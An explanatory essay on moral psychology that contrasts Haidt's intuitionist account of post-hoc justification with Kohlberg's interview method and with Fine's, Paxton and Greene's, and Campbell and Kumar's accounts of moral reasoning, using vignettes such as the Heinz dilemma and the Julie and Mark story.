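# Moral reasoning and moral intuition: competing definitions, and whether justification after the fact counts as reasoning

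## Judgement, intuition and reasoning: the background to the dispute

Moral psychology is the study of how people come to regard actions, persons and policies as right or wrong. One of its longest disputes is over whether people usually reach a moral verdict by reasoning, or reach the verdict first and then look for arguments to defend it. The two sides disagree about the evidence, but they also use "reasoning" for different mental activities, so part of the dispute is about what counts as reasoning. The same difficulty now arises with language models, AI systems that can produce a moral verdict and a page of reasons for it on request.

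A short story from Haidt's *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) has become the standard example. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister, are travelling in France during their summer vacation from college. One night, alone in a seaside cabin, they agree that sleeping together could be fun and would at least be new for both of them. Julie is already taking birth control pills, and Mark also uses a condom to be safe. They both enjoy it but decide not to do it again. They keep the night secret, which makes them feel closer to each other. Haidt asks whether it was OK for them to make love.

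Haidt, a social psychologist, wrote a story in which two siblings have sex without the usual harms. They use two contraceptives to prevent pregnancy, they feel closer afterwards rather than emotionally damaged, and nobody else finds out. Most people still condemn them, and many continue to do so after admitting that they cannot say why.

A reader might answer, "It was wrong, because a child of theirs might have had birth defects." Her verdict is that the act was wrong, and her stated reason is the danger to a child. The process that led to the verdict is whatever went on in her mind between the end of the story and her answer. She may have thought about children first and concluded that the act was wrong, or she may have recoiled at once and thought about children a moment later. Her answer does not show which, because she would say the same thing in both cases. Her reason is a poor one,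 since the siblings used two forms of contraception, but that does not show whether it led to her verdict. People can be moved by bad reasons and can also find good reasons for a verdict they reached in some other way.

### Intuition and the two kinds of process

A moral judgement is an evaluation of an act, a person or a policy as morally right or wrong, good or bad. Haidt defines the term by reference to virtues that a culture or subculture treats as obligatory for everyone, or for everyone of a certain kind. He deliberately leaves the boundary between moral and non-moral judgements vague, noting that in some health-conscious circles people look down morally on those who eat cheeseburgers and milkshakes. The dispute about reasoning depends little on where that boundary lies.

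A moral intuition is a moral judgement that appears in consciousness without any awareness of having searched for evidence, weighed it or drawn a conclusion. Someone hears about Julie and Mark, for example, and it simply seems wrong. The definition concerns only what the person is aware of, so a good deal of unconscious mental work may still lie behind the judgement. An intuition carries a feeling of approval or disapproval, but it is not the same thing as an emotion. Haidt insists that intuition and reasoning are both forms of cognition, and that the contrast between them is not a contrast between feeling and thought.

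The word "intuition" has a second use in philosophy, where intuitionism is the view that there are moral truths and that people grasp them by something like perception. A psychologist can say that most moral judgements are intuitions without accepting this view, because the intuitions might all be mistaken.

The psychological use rests on dual-process theory, the view that judgements come from two kinds of process. One is fast, effortless and automatic, and only its result reaches awareness, as when someone recognises a friend's voice on the telephone. The other is slow and takes effort, and the person can follow at least some of its steps, as when splitting a restaurant bill among seven people who ordered different things. The two typically run at the same time and can reach different conclusions. The story of Julie and Mark seems designed to produce such a conflict, because the act immediately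 strikes most readers as wrong, but a careful reader can find no victim.

Dual-process theorists still have to say how the fast and slow processes are related, and Haidt describes two possibilities. The slow process might be more capable but require more effort, taking over when the fast one cannot solve a problem easily. Or its main function might be to find arguments for conclusions the fast process has already reached. Both are compatible with dual-process theory, but the reader who talks about birth defects may be checking her reaction if the first is right, whereas she is defending it if the second is.

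The speed of a judgement also does not show whether it is rational. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* separates how a judgement comes about from how good it is, and gives the example of simple arithmetic, which is no less rational because people do much of it unconsciously. A practised doctor's or judge's moral intuitions may well be better than a novice's careful arguments.

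### Hume, Kant and the older quarrel

The argument is much older than psychology. In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that moral distinctions rest on sentiment. He thought reason can tell us that an action will kill many people, but we won't object to the action unless we care about those people. In Hume's words, morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of". Philosophers call this family of views sentimentalism.

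Hume thought that people judge morally only when they take what he called a general point of view, that of a disinterested but still sympathetic spectator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Morality* gives the case of a person who hates her enemy's courage. Her hatred is not yet a moral response, because she has not considered his courage from that point of view. So even on Hume's account people correct their first reactions, and it is fair to ask why that correction should not count as reasoning. Part of the answer is verbal, so the trouble over definitions began before psychologists took up the subject. Hume used what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) calls "an exceedingly narrow definition" of reasoning when he denied that there is any specifically moral kind. If moral reasoning means responsible thinking about what one ought to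 do, Hume had plenty to say about it.

Immanuel Kant, the German philosopher and Hume's main opponent on this question, held the philosophical form of rationalism, in which reason has the final authority. In his account, a person deciding what to do acts on a maxim, a principle such as "I will make false promises when I need money", and must ask whether she could will that everyone act on it. If she could not, the moral law forbids the act, whatever she feels about it.

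Hume and Kant were mostly answering different questions about moral judgement. Hume wanted to explain the judgements people make in ordinary life, while Kant wanted to know what could justify them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Kant said relatively little about what goes on in people's heads when they judge. In his notes he even remarked that theories of moral feeling offer a compelling explanation of how people actually judge, but he denied that feeling could supply the standard for judging. A Kantian can therefore accept that nearly everyone condemns Julie and Mark in a flash of disgust, while denying that the disgust justifies the condemnation. Haidt also separates explanation from justification, presenting his claim that reasoning rarely causes moral judgement as a description of people and not as advice about how they ought to judge.

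Psychological rationalists make a different claim, that reasoning produces people's moral judgements. This claim is more open to being disproved, because evidence about the mind could show it to be wrong. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget and the American Lawrence Kohlberg are the central figures. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, describe the tradition Piaget and Kohlberg founded as assuming that conscious, effortful reasoning produces moral judgement.

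### Kohlberg's interviews

Piaget asked children about small misdeeds. In one pair of stories, a boy breaks fifteen cups while trying to help his mother, and another boy breaks one cup while trying to steal cookies. According to Piaget, younger children look at the damage and think the first boy did worse, while children past about ten look more to what each boy intended. Kohlberg took up the idea that moral thinking develops in stages and extended it through adolescence into adulthood. *The Child as a Moral Philosopher* (Kohlberg, 1968) reports that he and his colleagues had followed the same 75 boys for twelve years, returning to them every three years.

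The method was to interview people about dilemmas. Kohlberg tells the best known in full in *Indoctrination versus Relativity in Value Education*. A woman is dying of cancer, and one drug might save her. The druggist who discovered it pays $200 for the radium in it and charges $2,000 for a small dose. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only about $1,000. He asks the druggist to sell it cheaper or let him pay later, but the druggist refuses. Heinz breaks into the store and steals the drug. The interviewer asks whether he should have done that.

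Kohlberg was interested in the reasons for an answer and had little interest in whether it was yes or no. In *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*, a textbook account, Crain (1985) explains that the interviewer asks why, and then asks whether Heinz had a right to the drug, whether he violated the druggist's rights, and what sentence a judge should give him. Kohlberg sorted the explanations into six stages on three levels, which he called preconventional (stages 1 and 2), conventional (3 and 4) and postconventional (5 and 6). The answers below are of the kind Crain reports or describes for each stage.

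| Stage | What makes an act right | An answer about Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Punishment and obedience | Authority permits it and nobody punishes it | Stealing is bad because you get punished |
| 2. Exchange | It serves one's own needs, or is a fair deal | He should steal it, since his wife may return the favour |
| 3. Good relationships | It comes from good motives and wins approval | He is a good man for wanting to save her |
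| 4. Social order | It respects the law and one's duties | If everyone broke laws for a good cause, there would be chaos |
| 5. Social contract | It respects basic rights and fairly agreed rules | Life matters more than property, so the judge should be lenient |
| 6. Universal principles | It follows principles of justice that are impartial between persons | Even the druggist would put life first if he might find himself in the wife's place |

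Kohlberg later stopped scoring anyone at stage 6, in part because the dilemmas could not separate it from stage 5. The general scheme survived.

Two people can give the same verdict and be at different stages. A small child and a grown man may both say that Heinz was wrong because stealing is against the law. When the interviewer asks for more, the child can add only that thieves go to jail, while the man explains what would happen to a society in which people picked which laws to obey. Kohlberg also gives an example of different reasons at the same stage, from a version of the dilemma about stolen food that he used in Taiwan. Many boys in a Taiwanese village said that a man should steal to feed his starving wife because her funeral would cost a lot. In a village of the Atayal, an aboriginal people of the island, funerals mattered less, and boys said that he should steal because he needed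 her to cook. Kohlberg put both answers at stage 2 because, despite the different local details, both treat the wife's life as useful to her husband.

Kohlberg's evidence was a justification, given aloud to an adult who had asked for one. To treat it as evidence of how the boy judged, one must assume that it reports thinking that really took place and that this thinking produced the verdict. Kohlberg's definition of moral reasoning made the first assumption look harmless. Haidt quotes him and two colleagues as writing that "moral reasoning is the conscious process of using ordinary moral language". On that definition, a boy who explains himself in moral language is more or less reasoning out loud, but his explanation need not be the source of his verdict. The boy who mentioned the funeral may have added up the costs and decided on theft. He may equally have found it unthinkable to let a wife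 starve, and then offered the stranger a practical-sounding reason. Kohlberg's scoring puts him at stage 2 either way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kohlberg "took it for granted" that the people he interviewed were engaged in some form of reasoning, and set out to discover its nature and quality.

Some of the doubts come from Kohlberg's own followers. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research*, keep much of his theory but reject the assumption that asking people to explain their moral judgements is the only reliable way to learn about the underlying processes. In their view, people can report what their thinking produced but not the operations that produced it. They also argue that an interviewer who credits people only with ideas they can put into words and defend will miss whatever they understand but cannot articulate.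 Their own instrument, the Defining Issues Test, relies on recognition, so people do not have to compose an argument. Haidt suspects that the interview itself gives a distorted picture of moral judgement. By challenging every answer (what if Heinz didn't love his wife?), a research psychologist forces people into long verbal argument, and may then conclude that moral judgement consists of such argument.

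Kohlberg's stages still have value. A person who can explain what laws do for a society can offer something in an argument that a person who can only mention jail cannot, and people spend a good part of their moral lives justifying themselves to one another. Kohlberg's scores can reasonably be read as a measure of that ability, but it is doubtful that they show how people reach their moral judgements.

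### Two separate questions

Few researchers now hold either extreme. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hybrid view as dominant. On this view, many everyday moral judgements arise suddenly, but people can reason their way to a new judgement when they face a new and difficult case, or sometimes an argument against what they already believe. Researchers still disagree about how often people do this, and they can't measure it without first deciding what counts as moral reasoning.

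The reader who condemns Julie and Mark first mentions birth defects, then remembers the contraception. She tries emotional harm, remembers that the siblings felt closer afterwards, and tries something else. Her thinking is conscious and effortful, and she is honest enough to drop an argument when it fails, but she never treats her verdict as something she might have to give up. Two psychologists could agree on every detail of what she did and still disagree about whether it was moral reasoning, because they apply the term to different mental activities. The one who says it was will find moral reasoning nearly everywhere.

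A definition of reasoning cannot settle whether her stated reasons show how she reached her judgement. Even if her search for arguments counts as reasoning, it may have had no part in making her condemn the siblings. If it does not count, another reader who gives a single reason and stops may still have named exactly what moved him. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about causes, which a verdict and a stated reason do not provide.

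## Haidt's definition, and the place it gives to justification after the fact

By Haidt's definition, the reader who keeps finding new arguments against Julie and Mark is engaged in moral reasoning, even though she never changes her verdict. Haidt doubts that people usually get their verdicts from moral reasoning, but he does not think they do little of it. "People undeniably engage in moral reasoning," he writes.

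Haidt defines a moral intuition as "the sudden appearance in consciousness of a moral judgment". He defines moral reasoning as "conscious mental activity" that consists of "transforming given information about people" and that people do "in order to reach a moral judgment". Each part of the definition of reasoning includes some kinds of thinking and excludes others.

Haidt calls mental activity "conscious" when it is intentional, effortful and controllable, and the person knows it is going on. Unconscious inference therefore does not count as reasoning, however clever it is. A nurse who senses at once that a colleague is bullying a patient has had an intuition, even if she is drawing on twenty years of experience. Spending an hour composing excuses for a friend does count as reasoning under this definition.

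The activity must also have steps, "at least a few of which are performed consciously". Haidt builds on Galotti's definition of everyday reasoning, which excludes "any one-step mental processes" such as gut reactions and sudden insights. The other steps can be unconscious, and any step can be biased or mistaken. A man who learns that his neighbour is foreign, recalls two news stories about foreign swindlers and concludes that the neighbour is dishonest has therefore reasoned morally in Haidt's sense, though badly.

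Haidt does not explain "transforming". On a natural reading, it means inferring something that the given facts did not state, as when someone learns that a man promised to come and did not, and concludes that he broke his promise. Repeating "it's just wrong" would not count. The restriction to information about people looks too narrow, since people also reason about principles. Six years later, in *The New Synthesis in Moral Psychology*, Haidt widened the phrase to people "and their actions" and allowed reasoning to end in a decision as well as a judgement, so that the definition covers a person working out what she herself ought to do.

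The last clause, about purpose, excludes thinking about people for other purposes, such as working out whether a borrower can repay a loan. Read literally, it also excludes any thinking people do after they reach a judgment, and Haidt believes most moral reasoning happens then.

### A quarrel in six links

Haidt's social intuitionist model has six links, each a process by which an intuition, a judgement or a piece of reasoning affects something else in the same person or in another. He briefly mentions a friend who complains that a man called Robert mistreated her. To fill in the case, suppose that Robert promised to help Anna move house and cancelled an hour beforehand, saying that his father was ill. Anna complains to Ben, who is also Robert's friend.

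| Link | In the quarrel | What causes what | Reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intuitive judgement | Anna reads the message and at once it strikes her that Robert has treated her badly | Anna's intuition causes her judgement | No |
| 2. Post-hoc reasoning | Before ringing Ben she looks for support: Robert promised, he has cancelled before, and she once helped him move | Anna's judgement causes her reasoning | Yes |
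| 3. Reasoned persuasion | She puts her case to Ben, who pictures her alone among the boxes and begins to feel annoyed with Robert | Anna's reasoning causes an intuition in Ben | Yes |
| 4. Social persuasion | Ben likes Anna and leans towards her view simply because she holds it | Anna's judgement causes an intuition in Ben | No |
| 5. Reasoned judgement | Ben works out that a sick parent comes before a promise to carry boxes, and concludes that Robert did nothing wrong | Ben's reasoning causes his judgement | Yes |
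| 6. Private reflection | Anna imagines getting such a call about her own father and feels sorry for Robert | Anna's reasoning causes a new intuition in her | Yes |

Haidt counts four of the six links as reasoning, and he thinks three of those four have real effects on moral judgement. The exception is the post-hoc link, where the judgement comes first and the reasoning follows from it.

The first four links form the core of the model. Haidt expects people to reach a verdict by private reasoning only rarely, mostly when their first intuition is weak and they have mental capacity to spare. If Ben's annoyance had been strong, it would probably have survived his argument. He would then have what Haidt calls a "dual attitude", saying that Robert did nothing wrong while still feeling that he did. Haidt thinks private reflection is also uncommon, though he grants that people do it when their intuitions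 conflict. He makes a partial exception for philosophers, who have long training in following arguments to conclusions they dislike.

Anna's reasoning therefore matters mainly for its effect on Ben, but Haidt doubts that Ben is moved by the logic of her case. He proposes that reasons persuade by triggering new feelings in the listener, so a photograph of Anna on the pavement with her furniture might have worked as well. Ben then replies with his own reasons, and they take turns going through the first three links. If one of them started without a strong view, they will probably end up closer together. If both started with strong and opposite intuitions, their arguments may only prompt each other to think of more objections and move them further apart.

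### The lawyer and the judge

Haidt compares a person asked for her reasons to a lawyer building a case, as opposed to a judge trying to find the truth. Both think hard and cite evidence, so the difference may not show until the evidence runs out. A judge who finds nothing against the accused should acquit, whereas a lawyer whose argument fails looks for another one, because she still has the same client. Anna behaves like the lawyer if she accuses Robert of lying about his father, learns that the father really was in hospital, and then complains that Robert should have sent someone in his place.

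Haidt lists three outward signs of post-hoc reasoning. People try to change the facts of the story or bring in side issues. Their judgement hardly shifts when the researcher makes large changes to the facts. And after giving their verdict, they take longer to offer the first real reason for it.

The comparison with a lawyer is misleading in one way, because a lawyer knows which side she is on, whereas Haidt thinks Anna sees herself as a judge. He calls this the "wag-the-dog illusion", the belief that one's reasoning (the tail) moves one's judgement (the dog). In *The New Synthesis*, he later compares reasoning to the press secretary of a secretive administration, who has to defend policies without knowing where they came from. This fits his theory better, since he holds that people have no access to the processes behind their intuitions.

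### Reasoning "in order to reach" a judgement already reached

For Haidt, Anna's search for support before she rings Ben is the typical case of moral reasoning, but it fits his definition worse than any other part of the quarrel. He defines reasoning as something people do in order to reach a judgement, yet he describes the post-hoc link as a search for arguments to support "an already-made judgment". Anna has her judgement before she starts. If Haidt means his definition strictly, neither she nor anyone else who argues for a settled verdict is engaged in moral reasoning. His best-known claim, that moral reasoning is usually post hoc, would then be false by definition. He would have to say instead that people seldom reason about morality, which he denies.

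Perhaps the judgement that Anna is trying to reach is Ben's, but that reading does not fit every case. Haidt does write that moral reasoning usually serves to influence other people's intuitions, and through them their judgements. On his research web page, *Moral Psychology*, he also says that people reason mainly "to prepare for social interaction". But a student explaining to a psychologist why incest is wrong is hardly trying to convert the psychologist, and Haidt treats such explanations as standard examples of post-hoc reasoning. Anna might also list Robert's faults to herself, with nobody to persuade. When Ben reasons privately about Robert, the judgement he is trying to reach is plainly his own, so the clause about reaching a judgement would have to mean different things in different links.

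Another possibility is that the clause describes what people believe they are doing. Anna may think she is working out whether Robert behaved badly when she is in fact collecting evidence against him. This reading fits the wag-the-dog illusion and probably covers many real cases. It does not cover people who know their minds are made up, such as those who condemn Julie and Mark. Haidt describes them as putting forward one argument after another, "never wavering in the conviction" that the siblings were wrong.

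Looking for support does help someone reach a judgement in one situation, when their intuitions conflict. Haidt imagines a person to whom abortion feels wrong when she thinks about the fetus and right when she thinks about the woman. If the two intuitions are equally strong, she may build a case for each in turn, until one case comes out better and that side begins to feel right. Her reasoning justifies each passing reaction after the fact, but it also helps produce her final view. Haidt's two descriptions of reasoning are therefore both true of her, though not both true of Anna, who feels only one way about Robert. Haidt thinks most people are usually like Anna.

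Haidt's definition is probably looser than its wording, with "in order to reach a moral judgment" meaning something like "in connection with a moral judgment". He takes his list of the steps in reasoning from research that compares ordinary people with scientists, who search for evidence, weigh it and reach a decision. The words "in order to" may simply reflect that model. The loose reading is the only one on which the post-hoc link counts as reasoning, as he says it does, and on which his main claim could be true. But it removes the only part of the definition that might have distinguished working out a verdict from defending one.

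Read this way, Haidt's definition sets few limits on the aim or quality of reasoning. A person can reason without being impartial or willing to change her mind, and her reasoning need not affect what she thinks. But the reasoning must be conscious. A psychologist who counted unconscious inference as reasoning could say that Anna reasoned her way to her verdict in the second it took to read Robert's message, and Haidt would have to call that a misuse of the word. His claim that reasoning rarely causes moral judgement depends partly on this restriction, because much of the processing that might have led Anna from the facts to her verdict counts as intuition on the grounds that she was not aware of it.

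### Four reasons for doubt

Haidt's first reason for doubting that reasoning causes moral judgement is that psychologists had overlooked how much the fast process does. People begin to evaluate a word or a face emotionally within a quarter of a second. Those who watch a stranger for as little as five seconds form almost the same impression as those who watch for much longer. These findings show that people can form a judgement very early, but they don't show whether later thought changes it.

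His second reason is motivated reasoning, in which people's wish to reach a particular conclusion biases their search for evidence. He distinguishes two kinds of motive, relatedness and coherence. Relatedness motives concern getting along with other people. In one study he cites, people who expected to discuss an issue with a partner whose views they knew shifted their stated attitudes towards the partner's before the conversation began. Coherence motives protect people's existing beliefs and their picture of themselves. When researchers showed students with strong opinions on the death penalty evidence from both sides, the students accepted what agreed with them and found fault with the rest. People also tend to stop looking as soon as they find one piece of support, even a weak one.

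The tendencies Haidt lists may not all be biases. *Bias and Reasoning* (2010), a philosophical reply to Haidt, draws on theories of when beliefs are justified to argue that these tendencies are sometimes legitimate. A doctor who has seen a treatment work for years is surely right to look harder at the one trial that found it useless. Motivated reasoning undermines the case against Haidt most clearly when the motive is unrelated to the truth, such as wanting to agree with someone you expect to talk to.

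The third reason is that people often explain their own behaviour in ways that cannot be right, as the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson had argued from experiments outside morality. Haidt suggests that people justify moral judgements in the same way, by drawing on a stock of norms from their culture. His best example is the children at the bottom of Kohlberg's scale, who say that an act is wrong because the person will get punished. If they judged by that rule, they would think that unpunished acts are fine. But when other researchers asked, young children said that hitting and hair-pulling were wrong even if they went unpunished. The child who mentions punishment is probably repeating what he has heard from adults. This argument is stronger than the general one about self-explanation because it rests on a comparison between the child's stated reason and his other judgements, which don't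 match it.

Haidt's fourth reason is that moral behaviour correlates more closely with moral emotion than with skill at moral reasoning. Psychopaths know the rules and understand the harm they do, but do not care about it. Patients with damage to the front of the brain, behind the bridge of the nose, can still reason, but they lose much of their emotional response and make disastrous decisions in their own lives. This evidence is about conduct, but Haidt's claim is about judgement. He reports that the same patients respond normally to hypothetical moral dilemmas, which if anything suggests that a person can reach an ordinary moral judgement without the emotion that usually accompanies it.

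Most of this research did not concern moral judgement, so Haidt offers his model as a plausible alternative and "not as an established fact". More direct evidence came from an experiment by Wheatley and Haidt, who used hypnosis to make people feel disgust at an arbitrary word and found that they condemned stories containing it more harshly. The experiment shows that a feeling can influence a judgement, but not how often feelings are the main influence.

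Haidt's claim is only a description, so he can also warn against trusting moral intuitions. He cites evidence that people who follow theirs often bring about poor, and sometimes disastrous, results in public policy. In his model, people are bad at looking for evidence against their own views, so to judge better, he advises them to talk to others whom they respect for their wisdom and open-mindedness, and let those people stir up conflicting intuitions.

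### Fine's reply

The psychologist Cordelia Fine (2006) argues in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?* that people's own reasoning affects their moral judgements more often and more directly than Haidt allows. She draws largely on research on stereotypes, which Haidt had also used. He cites an experiment by Devine to illustrate the intuitive link. Devine flashed words at participants too quickly for them to notice, and for one group most of the words related to a negative stereotype of Black people. That group then interpreted the behaviour of a man called Donald, which included refusing to pay his rent until his flat was repainted, as more hostile.

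Later experiments showed that people can prevent this. When Thompson and colleagues brought personality traits to participants' minds and then asked for their impressions of someone, most participants read the traits into the person. Those with a motive to be accurate did not, unless they also had to keep rehearsing a string of digits. Automatic processes need little attention, so a process that fails when people are busy rehearsing digits is probably slow and controlled. In another experiment, participants listened to an elderly woman named Hilda describe herself. Those who expected to work with her for a cash prize gave the least stereotyped account of her. They were also slower at a second task, switching off a light bulb whenever it came on, which suggests they were paying more attention to Hilda.

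Fine thinks these controlled processes fit Haidt's definition of moral reasoning, and in one respect they fit it better than his own central case. The participants who wanted to be fair to Hilda were thinking about her in order to reach a judgement they had not yet made. But the experiments do not show that these participants went through conscious steps. Paying attention and holding back a stereotype take effort but need not involve an argument. An impression of how hostile someone is may also not be a moral judgement.

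Fine's other main point is that an intuition may be the product of earlier reasoning. Monteith and Voils asked people low in prejudice to rate racist jokes, sometimes while doing a distracting task. Those who had admitted that their reactions to minorities fell short of their own standards liked the jokes more when distracted. Those who had reported no such gap disliked the jokes equally whether or not they were distracted. Fine suggests that the second group's disapproval had become automatic through practice. But these people may never have had the prejudice, and the study can't rule this out because it compared different people instead of following the same people over time. Work by Gollwitzer and colleagues is better evidence that deliberate thought can shape automatic reactions, because the researchers asked participants to form a plan not to judge people by stereotypes. Participants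 who formed the plan no longer showed the usual automatic effects.

Haidt could reply that his model already has a link for people who reason their way past an intuition. Fine answers that he describes this as rare and as leaving a strong intuition in place, and she thinks both claims are premature. More than nine in ten people say their reactions to stereotyped groups differ from how they think they should react. People who notice a fault in their intuitions may not correct it, however, and Fine accepts that nobody knows how often they do.

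One of her examples concerns justification. People who had watched a film of a brutal beating were afterwards harsher on defendants in unrelated negligence cases, but angry participants who expected to explain their judgements to a researcher avoided this. Expecting to give reasons changed their judgements before they had justified anything. Haidt treats the demand for reasons mainly as something that comes after a judgement and makes people defend it like lawyers. When people expect that demand, it can apparently improve the judgement itself.

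### What changed by 2008

Haidt and Björklund (2008), in *Social intuitionists answer six questions about moral psychology*, set out the model again at length. The Australian blog Club Troppo had already published long extracts from a draft of the chapter in *Morality of the herd?* (2006). The draft revises the model in several ways. It now defines a moral intuition as "an evaluative feeling" about a person's character or actions, which may appear only at the fringe of consciousness. The moral judgement is the conscious belief that follows, though Haidt and Björklund say this step is "not inevitable". Someone may feel a flash of dislike towards a member of a stigmatised group but, because of her other values, refuse to turn it into a judgement. This is close to Fine's point about interruption, although the draft refers to 2005 as the present and so probably predates her paper.

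The draft keeps the purpose clause in its definition of moral reasoning, but requires at least two conscious steps where Haidt had required "a few". It also says that reasoning is "usually engaged in after a moral judgment is made". Haidt did not include "usually" when he described the post-hoc link in 2001. With that word added, the timing describes most moral reasoning and no longer sounds like part of its definition. The definition then fits the minority of cases in which people reason their way to a judgment, but still not the majority, in which they have already made one.

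Haidt had also become more explicit that intuitions can be overridden. In *The New Synthesis* he gives them "primacy (but not dictatorship)" and discusses a brain-imaging study by Greene and colleagues that Fine had used against him. Participants had to say whether they would smother their own crying baby to stop enemy soldiers from finding and killing everyone in hiding. Those who said yes showed more activity in a region associated with abstract reasoning, and Haidt agrees with Fine that they were probably overriding their initial horror. He adds that there were no data on how people revise their first judgements outside the laboratory, but he still believes they seldom do so by reasoning alone. When a critic proposed that psychologists treat reasoning and intuition as equal partners, he replied in *Moral Psychology Must Not Be Based on Faith and Hope* (2010) that the partnership is "far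 from equal".

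## Paxton and Greene's definition: testing a judgement for consistency

Under Haidt's definition, a person can reason at length about a moral verdict without checking it. The psychologists Joseph Paxton and Joshua Greene proposed a narrower definition in *Moral Reasoning: Hints and Allegations* (2010). They define moral reasoning as conscious mental activity through which a person "evaluates a moral judgment for its (in)consistency with other moral commitments" (quoted in Saunders, *What Is Moral Reasoning?*, 2015). These commitments are the moral principles the person accepts and, in some cases, particular moral judgements they have already made.

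Saunders describes Paxton and Greene's definition as a modification of Haidt's in light of experimental findings. They still require reasoning to be conscious, but they drop the restriction to information about people and the words "in order to reach a moral judgment", which fitted Haidt's own examples badly. Instead, they require the reasoner to compare one moral view with others she holds.

Anna is angry with Robert for cancelling on the day she moved house, and she lists his earlier cancellations before she rings Ben. Haidt counts this as moral reasoning. Paxton and Greene would not, because she is collecting facts about Robert and not comparing her verdict with her other moral beliefs. Suppose she then remembers that in March she cancelled on a friend because her own mother was ill, and that she thought this was all right. If she asks herself whether she can hold both judgements, she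 is reasoning in Paxton and Greene's sense.

The reader who condemns Julie and Mark and mentions birth defects is a less obvious case. She drops that reason when she remembers the contraception, so she does check her reason against the facts of the story. But she never compares her verdict with her other moral views.

### Three statements that cannot all be true

Suppose that the same reader also believes people should be left alone in their private lives as long as they do no harm. She then accepts three statements:

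1. What Julie and Mark did was wrong.
2. Private acts between consenting adults are permissible if they harm nobody.
3. What Julie and Mark did was a private act between consenting adults, and it harmed nobody.

The second and third together imply that the act was permissible, which contradicts the first. She can restore consistency by giving up any one of the three.

She can give up the verdict. The story may go on disgusting her, but she no longer thinks that the siblings did anything wrong.

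She can give up the principle, but this would affect more than her judgement of this case. She has probably relied on it elsewhere, perhaps to defend a gay couple against neighbours who found them disgusting, and she would need another reason to defend them. She could instead narrow the principle to make an exception for siblings, but unless she can explain why being siblings matters, she has only restated her verdict.

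Or she can deny the third statement by finding a relevant difference between Julie and Mark and the people the principle is meant to protect. She might say that Julie and Mark gambled with their relationship, and that this is wrong even when it turns out well, just as driving home drunk is wrong even if you hit nobody. This is a reasonable answer, but it commits her to judging similar gambles the same way. Two close friends who spend a night together also gamble with their relationship. If she thinks they did nothing wrong, she needs a further difference (perhaps that people can make new friends but not new brothers), or she has to withdraw the answer.

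Logic doesn't determine which of these she should choose. The philosopher Gilbert Harman, in a 2011 talk called *Moral Reasoning*, warned against confusing two things that people call reasoning. One is an argument, an abstract structure of premises and conclusion. The other is something people do, which Harman takes to be a change in what they believe, feel or intend. The three statements form an argument, while the reader's response to them is reasoning in the second sense. She need not follow the order of the premises, and may well begin with the verdict she wants to keep and work backwards.

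Consistency also doesn't make her views good. Someone who thinks that any private act is wrong if it disgusts most people can consistently condemn both Julie and Mark and the gay couple.

A friend could also try to change her mind without mentioning any principle. He might describe Julie and Mark at seventy, still close, laughing about the cabin in France. If this softens her, a new feeling has displaced the old one, which is how Haidt thinks reasons usually persuade people. If she is unmoved, he cannot complain, because she has done nothing wrong. But a friend who shows her the three statements relies only on what she already accepts, so if she admits all three and changes nothing, he can fairly say that she owes him an answer. Harman quotes the psychologist Hugo Mercier, who thinks this kind of pressure involves reputation as well as truth, because people who cannot defend a judgement have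 to change their minds or be thought inconsistent and unreasonable.

Paxton and Greene's definition allows moral reasoning to come after the judgement. If anything, it requires the judgement to come first, because a person can't test a judgement until she has made one, or is at least considering one. Paxton and Greene therefore agree with Haidt that much moral reasoning happens after someone has made up her mind, but they disagree with him about what she has to do with the judgement at that point for her thinking to count as reasoning.

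The definition also requires less than it first appears to. As Saunders quotes it, a person has to evaluate her judgement but need not revise anything, so a reader who sees that her three statements conflict and keeps them all has met the requirement. A harder case is the reader who goes through her principles one by one until she finds one that condemns the siblings, and then stops. She has compared her verdict with her commitments, but she was looking only for agreement. If that counts as evaluating, Paxton and Greene's definition includes a good part of what Haidt calls post-hoc reasoning. The bracketed "(in)" in their definition suggests that they want her to look for conflict too.

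### From one case to another

People often argue about right and wrong without stating any principle. For example, a parent whose child has taken a classmate's toy asks the child how he would like it if somebody took his. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call this moral consistency reasoning, and they have built an account of moral reasoning on it. *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (Paulo, 2019) retells their main example, which comes from the Second World War.

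Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter, was fleeing the Nazis through the mountains after a failed mission. Snow-blind and near death, he collapsed at the door of a Norwegian family, who began to nurse him. The mother admired him, but she was sure the Germans would murder her family if they found out. She said, with great reluctance, that they had to give him up. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were in Jan's position. The thought of another family surrendering Marius repelled her, and she could find no morally relevant difference between the two young men. The family decided they had to help Jan, whatever the risk.

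Paulo shows how to set this out as a conflict between beliefs, much like the three statements about Julie and Mark. The mother believes they should surrender Jan and that the Oslo family should not surrender Marius. She also believes the cases do not differ in any way that matters, and that such cases call for the same judgement. She cannot hold all four beliefs, and she gives up the first because she is surest about Marius.

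Campbell and Kumar think it is more natural to say that the mother notices a clash between two reactions, which they call a practical inconsistency. A person can test for one by imagining that two similar cases are a single case and asking whether she could act on both of her responses at once. She could not, for example, both surrender a man and hide him. The responses may be beliefs, but they may also be emotions or motives, which cannot logically contradict each other.

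Campbell and Kumar break the process into five steps, which Paulo illustrates with an argument by the philosopher Peter Singer. Most people think it would be wrong to let a child drown in a nearby pond to avoid ruining a new suit. Many of them also think it is acceptable to spend money on luxuries when the same money could feed a starving child abroad.

The fast, automatic process first produces a response to each case: one must save the drowning child, but one need not save the starving one. In the second step, the person uses the slow process to notice that the cases are alike but her responses are not, and to look for a difference that would explain this. Distance is an obvious candidate. According to Campbell and Kumar, she consults her intuitions to find out whether distance matters to her. If distance in itself does not, the inconsistency starts to bother her, and in the third step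 she wants to get rid of it. In the fourth, she either revises whichever response now looks less tenable or comes up with another difference. She might say that only she can save the child in the pond, whereas thousands of people could feed the child abroad. In the fifth step, she tests this with a new case, such as Singer's, in which other people stand round the pond and do nothing. If she still thinks she would have to wade in, the presence of other possible rescuers was not the difference either, and she goes through the steps again.

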